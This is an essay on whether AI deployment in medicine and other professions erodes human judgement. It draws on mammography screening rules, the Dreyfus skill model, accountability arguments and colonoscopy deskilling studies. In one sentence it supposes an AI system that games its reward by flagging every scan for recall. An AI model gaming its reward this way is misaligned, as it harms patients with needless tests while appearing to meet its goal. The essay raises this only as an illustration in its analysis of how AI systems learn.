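# Judgement, consequences and AI: should deployment preserve human expertise?

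## The question and the argument for preserving expertise

Organisations are giving artificial intelligence (AI) a growing share of the work that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other trained people used to do. Some people hold that good judgement in such work depends on having lived with the consequences of one's decisions, caring about them, or having to answer for them. If they are right, an organisation that hands decisions to AI may take away the conditions under which people learn to decide well. The debate is about whether organisations should use AI in ways that preserve human expertise, and how they could do so.

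### A hospital's decision

Hospitals already face the choice in mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11-hospital public system, told a forum that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. He proposed that AI read breast scans first and that radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*. David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same forum that when his hospitals' AI gives a negative result for a woman not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The report of his remarks gives no matching figure for radiologists, so it doesn't show whether they or the AI read scans more accurately.

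Radiologists objected to Katz's suggestion. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would lead to injury and death. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. For now, the suggestion is only a proposal. According to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026), AI already helps radiologists sort urgent scans and sharpen images, but physicians still make the diagnoses and write the reports.

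A hospital that adopts AI image reading has to decide what its doctors will still do. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, AI has drafted scan reports since 2024. Samir Abboud, the chief of emergency radiology, checks the drafts, and a report that once took him as little as 75 seconds now takes about 45, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. Some European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses saving labour there by using AI either as the second reader or as a first reader that sorts the scans. Katz's plan uses AI to sort the scans, and it takes the most work away from doctors.

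The hospital must also decide what its doctors will learn. A 1997 US federal rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Quality standards*, sets out how doctors qualify to read mammograms and stay qualified. Before working independently, a doctor must normally have read at least 240 examinations within six months under the direct supervision of a qualified reader. To stay qualified, the doctor must read at least 960 over 24 months, and one who falls short must return to supervised reading. At least once a year, each clinic compares its readers' findings with later pathology results, and a designated physician tells the readers their own results.

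Katz's plan would make that arrangement harder to sustain. If the AI cleared 90% of screening scans and radiologists read only the rest, the hospital would have to screen 9,600 women to give one radiologist 960 screening readings, and 2,400 to give one trainee 240. Examinations of women with symptoms would make up part of the shortfall. But the trainee would see few normal scans, and would not see a cancer that the AI had missed until it was found in some other way. Doctors also could not use the yearly audit to learn from scans that none of them had read.

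The federal rule requires every mammography report to carry the name of the physician who interpreted the scan. When a trainee reads under supervision, the supervisor must review, discuss and confirm the diagnosis and sign the report before it enters the patient's records (eCFR). The supervisor therefore teaches the trainee and takes responsibility for the reading in one step. A hospital that lets AI clear scans alone has to find another way to do both.

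### Terms

Judgement here means deciding well in a particular case that rules do not settle, including recognising when a rule should not be followed. Expertise is reliable skill in a field, which people acquire through long practice with feedback. A radiologist, for example, needs expertise to recognise a suspicious mass, and judgement to decide how far to investigate a woman's lump when her mammogram looks normal. A high-stakes decision is one in which a mistake can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood.

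The developer builds an AI system and the deployer uses it, so the hospital is the deployer in the mammography case. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Under the Act's definitions, which Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, an organisation is also a provider if it has a system built and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissioned its own image reader could therefore be both provider and deployer.

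Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. Kay Wu, writing for a radiology journal's newsletter, gives the example of a trainee looking at a scan on which the AI has highlighted and labelled a small spot. The trainee shows automation bias if they report the spot as suspicious because the AI did, even though older scans show that it has not changed in years. A trainee who agrees with the AI after weighing the older scans may also be wrong, but not because of automation bias.

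People who design oversight of AI say a person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Abboud, who checks drafts, is in the loop. Under Katz's plan, radiologists would be in the loop for abnormal scans. For scans the AI called normal, they would be on the loop only if the hospital had someone watch the results with the power to call a patient back. Otherwise no doctor would take part in the decision.

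A person on the loop has to notice problems without being prompted. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of a European paper, warns that most systems cannot accurately detect their own limits and so may not hand over control when they should. In its checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

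### The preservation argument

The case for keeping people in practice has five premises:

1. Good judgement in some high-stakes work depends on consequences.
2. AI deployment removes work through which people acquire and keep that judgement.
3. Society will still need human judgement of this kind.
4. Organisations left to themselves will maintain too little of it.
5. Some available measure maintains it at a cost worth paying.

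The conclusion is that deployers, and the bodies that regulate them, should arrange AI deployment to preserve human expertise.

Premise 1 ties judgement to real decisions. It can mean that people learn judgement only from the results of their own decisions, that only someone who cares about the outcome can judge, or that the person who decides must be answerable. Without this premise, a hospital could let AI read every scan and still train its doctors on archived images with known outcomes, so it wouldn't have to reserve live decisions for them. The word "some" matters because the premise may hold for reading ambiguous scans but not for measuring tumours.

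The arithmetic of the 9,600 screenings illustrates premise 2, but deploying AI can also move work around without removing it. A radiologist who no longer reads hundreds of normal scans may spend the time on difficult ones and gain more practice in judgement. A hospital where that happened would have no loss of expertise to prevent. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports early signs of skill loss in medicine and software, but the premise has to hold in each field separately.

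A skill can also disappear without harm, which is why the argument needs premise 3. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it shows how the preservation argument could fail even if AI wiped out a skill. Wu (2026) replies in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. That reply holds as long as the machine makes mistakes that a trained person would catch.

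Timing makes premise 3 hard to assess. A doctor who begins training in 2026 may still be practising in the 2050s, so a hospital that cuts training now is betting on what AI will be able to do decades from now.

Premise 4 concerns employers' motives. A hospital that expects to need skilled readers in 2040 has a reason to train them, and some employers are already taking precautions. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. If most employers did enough of this, the conclusion would be true but would require no change from them. A case for outside pressure therefore needs a reason to expect employers to do too little, such as a hospital's fear that a rival will hire away the doctors it has trained.

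Even if a loss of expertise is real and harmful, that is no reason to adopt a measure that does not work or costs more than it saves. Premise 5 therefore needs estimates of what a measure costs and how well it works. Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act* offers an illustrative budget for a service that pays radiologists $250,000 a year to read films at about $10 each. In the first phase, AI clears the normal films but radiologists still glance at each one, and the payer saves $49,500 a year, enough for a first-year trainee's stipend. In a later phase, normal films need only an institutional sign-off, and the saving rises to $235,125. At those assumed prices, having radiologists glance at the normal films costs $185,625 a year. The budget does not show whether glancing at films keeps radiologists skilled, and the money might do more good if spent on trainees or better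 AI.

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension because the more capable AI is, the more work it takes from people and the less anyone needs them to be able to do that work. The argument is strongest when AI is good enough to take over most of the practice but still makes mistakes that only a practised person would notice. A field may pass through that stage quickly or stay in it for decades, and much of the disagreement about preservation is over which to expect.

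The argument also needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an independent 80 per cent chance of being true would give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance. Advocates can answer that preservation is a form of insurance, and that people insure against much less likely events.

Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) makes the argument in this precautionary form. It describes today's gains from AI as spending an inheritance, the expertise of people who trained before the tools existed and learnt by working through hard problems unaided and being corrected. It argues that juniors now do less of that work, that firms hire fewer of them, and that the loss does not show up in any figure managers watch. Its proposed remedies include phases of early-career training without AI and professional examinations that certify what a candidate can do alone.

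The essay uses the pocket calculator as a precedent. Schools had pupils learn arithmetic by hand and brought in calculators once the pupils could recognise a wrong answer. The author thinks AI calls for a stricter version of this sequence because, unlike a calculator, it may give wrong answers within its domain. AI also frames the problem, and it saves a student the work of writing a whole essay, whereas a calculator saved a few seconds.

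The comparison supports only part of the argument. A pupil doing sums gets practice and feedback from a teacher, but a wrong answer has no serious consequences. If practice and feedback are enough to form judgement, a classroom or an archive of old scans can provide them, and hospitals need not reserve live decisions for trainees. The essay also gives little support for premise 5. Its author says that acting now would sacrifice little, yet concedes a real conflict between this quarter's productivity and the growth of capable people over a decade, and quantifies neither.

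### A second argument: someone must answer

Another reason to want a person to decide is accountability, which is separate from skill. When a report is wrong and a cancer goes untreated, the patient can ask the doctor who signed it to explain, and a court or licensing board can hold that doctor to account. They can't do the same with software. On this view, a person should make the decision even if the AI reads scans better than any radiologist and no radiologist loses skill, because someone must answer for it. Opponents can reply that the hospital or the developer could answer instead.

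People often confuse the demand for human accountability with the argument for preserving expertise, but the two call for different things. A hospital could keep its radiologists sharp by having them read scans in parallel with an AI, while acting only on the AI's readings. That might preserve expertise, but no person would have made the decision. Another hospital could pay an administrator to sign whatever the AI produced. Every report would then carry a person's name, but that person would lack the expertise to judge it. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises the broader question of whether a person's mere presence in automated decision-making implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

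The need for someone to answer for a decision is a reason to preserve expertise if answering means being able to explain the decision. A doctor who has to explain why a scan was normal must be able to read scans, which takes practice. If answering only means accepting blame or paying compensation, the doctor doesn't need that skill.

### Four measures

Those who want to keep people in practice, or keep them responsible, mostly propose some form of these:

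- **Apprenticeship:** beginners do real work under an experienced practitioner, who increases their responsibility in steps.
- **Required practice:** experienced practitioners do part of their work without AI, to keep the skill or to test whether they still have it.
- **Accountability rules:** a law, a professional body or an employer settles who must give reasons, and who bears the penalty or the cost, when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong.
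- **Human sign-off:** a decision takes effect only after a named person has approved it.

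## Three ways judgement can depend on consequences

The first premise of the preservation argument, that good judgement in some high-stakes work depends on consequences, can rest on any of three claims:

- **Learning claim:** people acquire good judgement only by making decisions and experiencing the results.
- **Caring claim:** only someone to whom the outcome matters can judge, rather than merely calculate.
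- **Answerability claim:** whoever makes a high-stakes decision must be someone whom others can ask for reasons and hold to account.

Any of these could be true while the other two were false. If radiologists learn to judge only by reading real scans and finding out who had cancer, a bored veteran might still read as well as a devoted one, and a hospital might pay for mistakes out of a fund without ever questioning a doctor. If the only requirement is that a reader care about the patient, a doctor could have learnt entirely from archived scans and not have to explain her readings to anyone. If the only requirement is that someone answer for each reading, a hospital could give the job to an indifferent doctor who had learnt from textbooks, as long as patients could demand reasons from her and a licensing board could discipline her.

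The claims also need different evidence. A trial could refute the learning claim by showing that simulators alone train equally good doctors, but it could not refute the answerability claim, which is about how people ought to arrange decisions.

*Heavy is the Head* similarly divides judgement into knowledge, conviction and accountability. Its author, who leads a team that studies data about a company's staff, expects AI to match much of the knowledge people gain from experience. It may even find a substitute for the lessons people feel in their bodies, such as the dread of discovering an error the morning after a decision. But the author does not think more data could make software accountable for a mistake.

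### The learning claim

*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) summarises an influential account of how adults pass from following rules to acting on intuition. Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, developed the account with his brother Hubert, a philosopher. The paper's main examples are driving and chess.

1. **Novice.** An instructor gives the learner rules that need no understanding of the situation, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. A learner who follows that rule on a hill may stall the car.
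2. **Advanced beginner.** After enough examples, the learner recognises things that nobody can fully define, such as the sound of a straining engine, and follows looser maxims about them.
3. **Competent performer.** The learner now notices more than they can handle, and copes by choosing a plan that settles what to attend to. A driver on a curved exit road weighs up the conditions, decides that the car is going too fast, and then works out how to slow down.
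4. **Proficient performer.** The learner sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do. The driver feels that the car is going too fast, then chooses between braking and easing off the accelerator.
5. **Expert.** The response comes with the perception. The driver's foot lifts off the accelerator without any deliberation.

*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds a sixth stage, mastery, for people who deliberately try alternatives to what already works and accept that they may do worse for a while.

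Consequences become important at the competent stage. Situations differ in more ways than an instructor can list, so nobody can write rules for choosing a plan. Competent learners have to choose for themselves and feel responsible for the result, whereas a novice whose car stalls can blame the rule. According to Dreyfus, the elation or remorse that follows strengthens the ways of seeing a situation that worked and weakens those that failed. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of a cook whose hot dish goes cold before the guests are ready to eat. Next time, the low burner will stand out to the cook as a way to keep the dish warm.

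Dreyfus thinks learners have to take responsibility for their choices and replay them in their minds until the successes and mistakes sink in. He thinks some strong feelings, such as fear of looking foolish, don't help.

Dreyfus's evidence is thin for such a strong claim. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, published in 1984, which found that trainees who held back emotionally stopped improving and eventually burnt out. Observations like these cannot easily separate the effect of emotion from the effect of practice, since nurses who care about their mistakes may also study harder. Dreyfus writes only that deeply felt reward or remorse "seems to be necessary".

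Dreyfus's examples also show that the stakes can be low. Chess players feel their mistakes in the pit of the stomach, though nobody gets hurt. So even if Dreyfus is right, trainees need only make choices and care how they turn out. Archived scans might be enough for that, if trainees had to commit to a reading before learning whether the woman had cancer. Anyone arguing that trainees need live decisions would need evidence that they do not care enough about a wrong answer when it cannot harm a patient.

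#### Do experts analyse?

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, argues in *The Future of Expertise* (Gobet, 2018) that chess research contradicts the Dreyfus brothers' account of experts. He reads the Dreyfus brothers as claiming that experts act on pure intuition, without searching through possible moves or analysing them. In work first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud while they chose a move, and found that they looked ahead a good deal.

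Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, reply that Gobet ignored the qualification that experts do without deliberation only "when things are proceeding normally". A chess master who senses an opportunity may calculate a series of moves, then use intuition to assess the position they lead to. Dreyfus also thinks such calculation cannot be crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. In one experiment, he had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers spoken at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

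The qualification did not satisfy Gobet (2018), who points out in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)* that every transcript from De Groot's standard experiment contains evidence of search. One of the positions was ordinary enough that several players noticed it resembled positions they knew. He finds the brothers' 1986 book inconsistent about unusual situations, since it states both that experts calculate in them and that they do not.

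Rousse and Dreyfus later distinguished two kinds of deliberation. An expert with no sense of what is going on falls back on rules and calculation. An expert who already has an intuition may test it or try to improve on it when the stakes are high and there is time. This removes the contradiction, and it could explain De Groot's results, since a player thinking aloud has time to deliberate. But it also means that experts rely on intuition alone less often. A doctor deciding whether to operate often faces high stakes and has some time, so on the revised account she may well deliberate too. That brings the Dreyfus view closer to Gobet's view in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012) that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

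Neither side thinks people become experts without long experience, so the dispute doesn't undermine the learning claim. It does affect what trainees need. If experts analyse as well as intuit, instructors can teach part of their skill by explaining it, and students can learn some of it from other people's cases.

#### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Living with the results of one's decisions is not enough to produce good judgement. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who decided well under pressure, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through practice and feedback.

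A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse can meet both conditions, because burning buildings probably give early signs and commanders attend many fires. A stock picker is much less likely to meet them, since any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it. Kahneman and Klein also describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. He had plenty of experience and saw the results, but he learnt the wrong lesson because he had caused the illnesses that seemed to confirm his hunches.

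Even accurate feedback may fail to change a person's mind. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He learned from the training school's figures that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt he understood each new candidate.

The "only" in the learning claim is probably too strong as well. Kahneman and Klein suggest that experienced fire commanders have imagined many more fires than they have fought, over years of thinking and talking about the work. It is more defensible to say that people need many cases with prompt and accurate feedback, and that deciding some of those cases themselves helps. Radiologists who clear a scan may wait a year or more to learn that they missed a cancer, so they may learn something from the yearly audit under US federal rules that they would not learn from daily practice.

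*Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, a later restatement of these conditions, requires that outcomes be learnable, "whether by humans or algorithms". This is a problem for defending human work with the learning claim, because a field regular enough for people to learn from its results may also be regular enough for a machine to do so.

### The caring claim

Dreyfus recalls the philosopher John Haugeland saying that chess programs are good at reaching their goal, but when it comes to winning "they do not give a damn". The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

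Smith distinguished judgement from reckoning, his word for the calculation at which computers excel. By judgement he meant deliberation that is fair and open-minded, rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who knew him for over 30 years, sets out his reasoning in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Smith argued that a system can think about an object in the world only if it can distinguish how things are from how they appear, and only if the difference matters to it. His reason seems to be that otherwise nothing would lead the system to give up a description that no longer fit the world.

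Hauser, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence; Cloud Ethics (Dual Review)*, uses the rule-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s to illustrate the problem. Such a system might suggest boiling an infected kidney, which would satisfy the rule by clearing the infection but would also kill the patient. A doctor can see that a rule has stopped serving its purpose because she cares about the patient, which gives her a standard that someone who cares only about following the rule doesn't have.

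Smith called this kind of caring a "dispassionate passion", a commitment to the world that allows for fairness. It is different from having something to lose. A judge with a financial stake in the verdict also cares about the outcome, but in a way that should disqualify them from the case.

Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that required judgement. He also feared that reckoning would impress them so much that they would come to expect less than judgement from one another. If he was right about the second fear, using AI could damage human judgement even in organisations where people still make the decisions.

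Smith wrote before the current generation of chatbots. Mitchell counts AI's later achievements, including mathematics medals, complex computer code and fluent conversation, as reckoning, and thinks that AI still lacks judgement. Her reading protects the caring claim from counterexamples, but if everything an AI does well counts as reckoning, the claim no longer predicts that an indifferent system will decide badly. A patient might then reasonably prefer an accurate reckoner to a doctor with judgement who makes more mistakes.

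A defender can make the claim testable by predicting that indifferent systems will miss things nobody told them to look for. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a military example. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, yet miss something that should make a commander hesitate. Wood and Rebera argue that the human ability to respond to such things is hard to codify, since engineers would otherwise probably have coded it into the machine.

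This argument doesn't show that a system has to care about anything to learn a skill that can't be written down as rules. Engineers can't program such a skill by hand, but machine learning systems pick up many patterns that nobody has written down, much as a child learns to tell dogs from cats without being able to state the difference.

Hauser wishes Smith had considered what happens when people lack judgement. Racism and sexism existed in people long before they appeared in algorithms, so putting a person in charge does not guarantee good judgement. The caring claim is therefore a reason to choose people who care about those affected, but a rule that only requires a person cannot ensure that the person cares.

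### The answerability claim

A radiologist who loses her licence can still read scans as well as she could before. She has the same memory, training and concern for patients, but she is no longer allowed to sign reports. She has lost a social standing that other people gave her and could take away. Being answerable is also a social standing, in which others have the right to demand someone's reasons, and to impose a penalty or require amends if the reasons are bad. As with debt, nobody could discover that a person is answerable by examining their mind.

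A company has no mind of its own, but a patient can sue it and a court can make it pay.

Giving reasons does not make an AI system answerable. A chatbot can give reasons for a diagnosis on request, and they may be better than the doctor's. But if a patient finds them inadequate, the chatbot can only offer another explanation, and the patient has to turn to a person or an organisation for anything more.

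In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that this standing comes from the commitments people make to each other at work. They draw on Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who in 1986 described organisations as networks of requests, offers and promises. A professional who passes AI-generated work to a client vouches for it. If it fails, the professional has to make amends and restore trust.

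Roman law had an older version of the idea. A judge who gave a biased or corrupt verdict had "made the case their own", as *Heavy is the Head* puts it, and had to compensate the person he had wronged. He was liable because he had misused his office, even if he had understood the case perfectly.

Mental abilities still matter, because a person needs them to be answerable. Nobody holds an infant to account, and Wood and Rebera think that human beings have a capacity for moral responsibility that machines lack. But people can have this capacity without the standing to answer for a particular judgement. A hospital visitor, for example, is capable of moral responsibility but does not answer for anyone's mammogram.

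None of this settles the objection that a hospital could answer for its AI's decisions by compensating patients. To meet it, a defender must explain why whoever answers for a decision must also make it. One possible reason is that a hospital owes each patient an explanation from someone who weighed her case and could have decided otherwise. A hospital that only compensates her can tell her how often the AI is wrong, but it may be unable to tell her why the AI cleared her scan. This obligation, if it exists, would hold even if experiments showed that people decide no better when they have to answer for their decisions.

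### Three test cases

The claims come apart in practice when a decision-maker or adviser meets some of the conditions and not others.

| Case | Learnt from results? | Cares about those affected? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired surgeon who advises | Yes | Probably | No |
| AI trained by reinforcement | Yes | No, on Smith's view | No |
| Trader with a reckless bonus scheme | Yes, but from misleading results | Not enough | Yes, but for the wrong thing |

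#### The retired surgeon

A retired surgeon who advises former colleagues on difficult operations may have no licence to lose and no legal liability for her advice. Her advice can still be excellent, because she learnt from decades of her own operations and cares what happens to the patient. She is a counterexample to the cruder idea that nobody can judge well without something to lose.

Her case does not refute any of the three claims. Under the answerability claim she may advise, but the operating surgeon must decide and answer for taking her advice. The learning claim gives her colleagues a reason for caution, because techniques change and she will not find out how her advice turned out unless someone tells her.

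#### The AI trained on outcomes

NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* explains that in reinforcement learning, a program discovers by trial which actions earn the most reward, without being told which to take. Its examples of learning from experience include AlphaGo, which beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

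David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems that learn mainly from human data will give way to systems that act over long periods, observe what happens and learn from the results. Sutton presented their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in a talk that the Canadian institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton would still use human feedback if it reflected the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tasted. Scoring the recipe without baking the cake would not provide that kind of feedback.

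The learning claim faces a serious objection as a defence of human superiority. If people can learn from consequences what rules cannot teach them, machines presumably can too, and from more cases than a doctor sees in a career. In Dreyfus's account, elation and remorse strengthen approaches that worked and weaken those that failed, which is roughly what rewards do to a program in training. Anyone who thinks emotion adds something more has to say what it is. The answer that the machine does not really care relies on the caring claim, not the learning claim.

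Go and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because success can be checked quickly and reliably. Reinforcement learning is often harder to apply in medicine. A system that learnt by trying treatments on patients would harm some of them, and a missed cancer may take years to appear in the data. If the reward counted only the cancers found, the system would learn to call every woman back for more tests. People also face slow and misleading feedback, so these difficulties do not show that doctors will always have the advantage. Silver and Sutton's forecast does not show that AI can acquire judgement in any particular profession either.

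The objection shows that even if people learn by deciding, it doesn't follow that only people can judge. It doesn't refute the claim that people learn by deciding. A hospital that needed skilled doctors would still have to know how doctors learn, however well its AI had learnt.

#### The trader

Suppose a trader's bonus is a tenth of any annual profit he makes for his bank, and he pays nothing towards a loss. One strategy has a 90 per cent chance of making £10 million in a year and a 10 per cent chance of losing £200 million. On average, it costs the bank £11 million a year but earns the trader £900,000. He has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without a loss, and if he does, every result in that time will seem to confirm that the strategy works.

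The trader makes real decisions, sees the results and has a great deal at stake, but none of this gives him good judgement. His case shows how advocates need to refine each claim. People learn well only if the results they experience are representative of the results that matter. They must care about the people whose money they are risking, not just about their own bonus. What they have to answer for also matters, because if the trader's manager asks only about this year's profit, answering to her encourages the gamble.

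The trader takes too much risk because he shares the gains and not the losses, but doctors can have a reason to take too little. In defensive medicine, a doctor orders a test or avoids a risky operation mainly to guard against a lawsuit. A radiologist who expects blame for a missed cancer, but none for a needless biopsy, has a reason to call back women whose scans she believes are normal.

A critic might conclude that an AI with nothing to lose would decide more fairly than either of them. This is an objection to the view that decision-makers should have personal stakes. It also weakens the practical case for answerability, since holding people to account often gives them such stakes. It weakens the claim about caring much less, because a radiologist who practises defensively is putting her own interests ahead of the patient's.

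Replacing the radiologist with an AI might not remove the bias. A developer that feared lawsuits over missed cancers could set its AI to flag every doubtful scan. A hospital could do more to reduce the bias by reviewing needless biopsies as closely as missed cancers, whether a radiologist or an AI read the scans.

### What each claim would justify

If the learning claim is even roughly true, organisations that will need people with judgement must let staff make decisions and tell them how those decisions turned out. Rousse and Scapini, for example, recommend "bounded but consequential assignments" for novices. But the learning claim gives no reason to keep AI away from work that nobody needs for training. If reading one scan in ten were enough to keep radiologists skilled, the claim would be no objection to a hospital leaving the other nine to AI.

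The caring claim would justify reserving some decisions for people even if the world had more than enough experts. The best candidates are decisions that may require someone to set a rule aside, such as whether to keep treating a dying patient. Requiring a person to sign off would not be enough, since they could approve a machine's recommendation without thinking about the patient. The case for reserving these decisions would no longer hold if engineers built a system that cared about outcomes. Smith saw no sign of such a system, but he took seriously the prospect of living alongside intelligent machines.

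The answerability claim supports accountability rules and human sign-off. But *Heavy is the Head* points out that a person who approves a decision without the time, context or power to challenge it is not really accountable for it.

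## How expertise is lost, or never formed, when AI does the work

A person who approves an AI's decisions may lack the skill to challenge them. Some people once had the skill and lost it, others never acquired it, and others learnt the AI's mistakes. An employer has to look for each of these problems in a different way.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. To detect deskilling, an employer has to test people without the tool, both before they start using it and again later. Ideally, the employer also tests colleagues who never use the tool, since performance can fall for other reasons.

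Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Testing the resident before and after using AI would show no loss, because the resident never had the skill. To detect never-skilling, a hospital would have to compare residents who learnt with AI to residents who learnt without it, and test both groups without AI.

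Experienced people can have the same problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case. If AI handles that kind of case from the start, the clinician may never learn to handle it.

Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct practice. Suppose an AI regularly labels a harmless type of calcium deposit in the breast as suspicious, and a trainee who learnt with it does the same when she reads scans alone. She might still score well overall, perhaps better than trainees who never used AI. So an examiner would have to test her on scans that the AI misreads, and check whether she makes the same mistakes more often than those trainees do.

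As an example of mis-skilling, Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues. Medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. This shows that bad advice misled the students while they had it. To show mis-skilling, researchers would have to remove the advice and find that the errors persisted.

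### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure.

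In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days but not others. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of the 648 procedures (22.4%) they did without AI in the three months after.

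*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway |
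|---|---|---|
| Study | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI |
| Measure | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI during the later unaided procedures | Still in use on other days | Withdrawn |
| Experienced doctors' unaided rate | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
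| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI with the odds before, so a value below 1 means detection fell. The confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The Polish interval lies entirely below 1, but the Norwegian interval includes 1, so the Norwegian data are compatible with no change.

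The Norwegian results are also compatible with a substantial loss. The bottom of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, would lower a detection rate of 28.3% to about 23%, and the top would raise it to about 31%. The experienced doctors could therefore have lost five percentage points, nearly as much as the Polish doctors, or gained two. Of the six, three found polyps less often after using AI and three found them more often.

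The two intervals also overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An effect that lowered a doctor's rate from 28% to between 23% and 26% would fit both studies, though they measured slightly different things.

#### Why the results may differ

The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not detect the loss if doctors who get used to AI start to miss mainly small growths. Such a loss is plausible because AI helps most with small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were less than 10 millimetres across.

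If the Polish doctors missed only small adenomas, the harm to patients may have been modest. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the ones most likely to become cancerous, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. But advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the confidence interval for this result includes a fall of about half.

The Polish doctors also knew that the AI would return within days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once AI is gone. A doctor who usually has AI to help find polyps may look less carefully on the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused, and feel less responsible, when they make decisions without it.

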